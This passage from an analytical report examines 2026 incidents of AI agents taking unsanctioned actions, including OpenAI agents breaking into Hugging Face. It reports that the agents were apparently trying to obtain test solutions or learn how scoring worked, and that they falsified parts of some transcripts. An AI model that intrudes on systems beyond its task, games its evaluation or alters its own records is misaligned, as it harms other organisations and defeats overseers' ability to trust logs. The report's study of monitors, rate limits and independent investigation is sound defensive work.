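| Low | UK AI Security Institute tests | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | The institute | About two actions in each affected run |
| Unclear | Probing of Hugging Face, May 2026 | Files sent from two hijacked accounts | An outside researcher, months later | Depends on the number of files |
| Unclear | Medicare portal, June 2026 | Access to one portal | OpenAI learned of it in August | Depends on the number of requests |

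In two of the four high-volume cases, the total across agents or accounts was far more revealing than the count for any one of them. This supports the earlier argument for shared limits on an owner or a resource. To set a shared limit, an operator needs to know which agents or accounts belong together. This is easier for a company that runs its own agents than for a provider whose attackers hide their activity by spreading it across thousands of accounts.

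In the low-volume cases, a novelty rule might have had more to work with than a count.

### How reliable the reports are

The companies involved wrote most of these accounts. OpenAI reported on its own agents and response, and Hugging Face reported on its own defences. noze points out that Hugging Face's technical timeline still lacks independent forensic confirmation. Anthropic's reports describe attacks the company itself detected, so they reveal little about any it missed.

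METR's investigation is more independent, but OpenAI set its scope and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days in total and took no payment, though they used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They did not examine OpenAI's response or check the claims in its report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI limited the review to 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official scope as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later, so their investigation provides little independent evidence about the first three warnings.

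They also acknowledge that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, because the transcripts were so long. They say they considered how their report might affect other companies' willingness to invite outside investigators, and that this influenced some of the wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The accounts sometimes disagree about what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. This disagreement affects what a goal-based detector should look for, but the number of actions is nearly the same under either account.

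The records may also be incomplete or false. The figure of 17,600 covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, in some cases making it look as if they had run a different command. All the changes they saw were small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors use. These cases show why an operator should keep a separate log that the agent cannot edit.

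Published cases are also a biased sample, because an intrusion that crashes a server or hits another company is much more likely to become public than one improper email. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them. The table's four high-volume cases therefore do not show that most agent failures are high-volume. The reports do not include comparable records of harmless sessions, which are needed to calculate the false positive rate of an alarm that would have caught these cases.

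The biggest gap is that nobody has rerun any of these incidents with a behavioural baseline or a rate limit switched on. OpenAI came closest, using other safeguards. It ran a reviewing model over records of the July attack and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It also says its current system for monitoring a model's written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. Both findings are OpenAI's own tests or estimates, made after it knew what to look for, and both safeguards examine the content of an agent's activity instead of counting its actions.

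The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to have enough access to establish which safeguards were active, why the agents misbehaved and whether the developer's planned changes would address the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months. With complete logs and a matching set of harmless sessions, investigators could replay an incident through a baseline and measure when it would have raised an alarm. Replaying the logs would be less conclusive for a rate limit, because agents that receive a refusal may slow down, try another route or ask another agent to continue, and the original logs can't show which they would have done.
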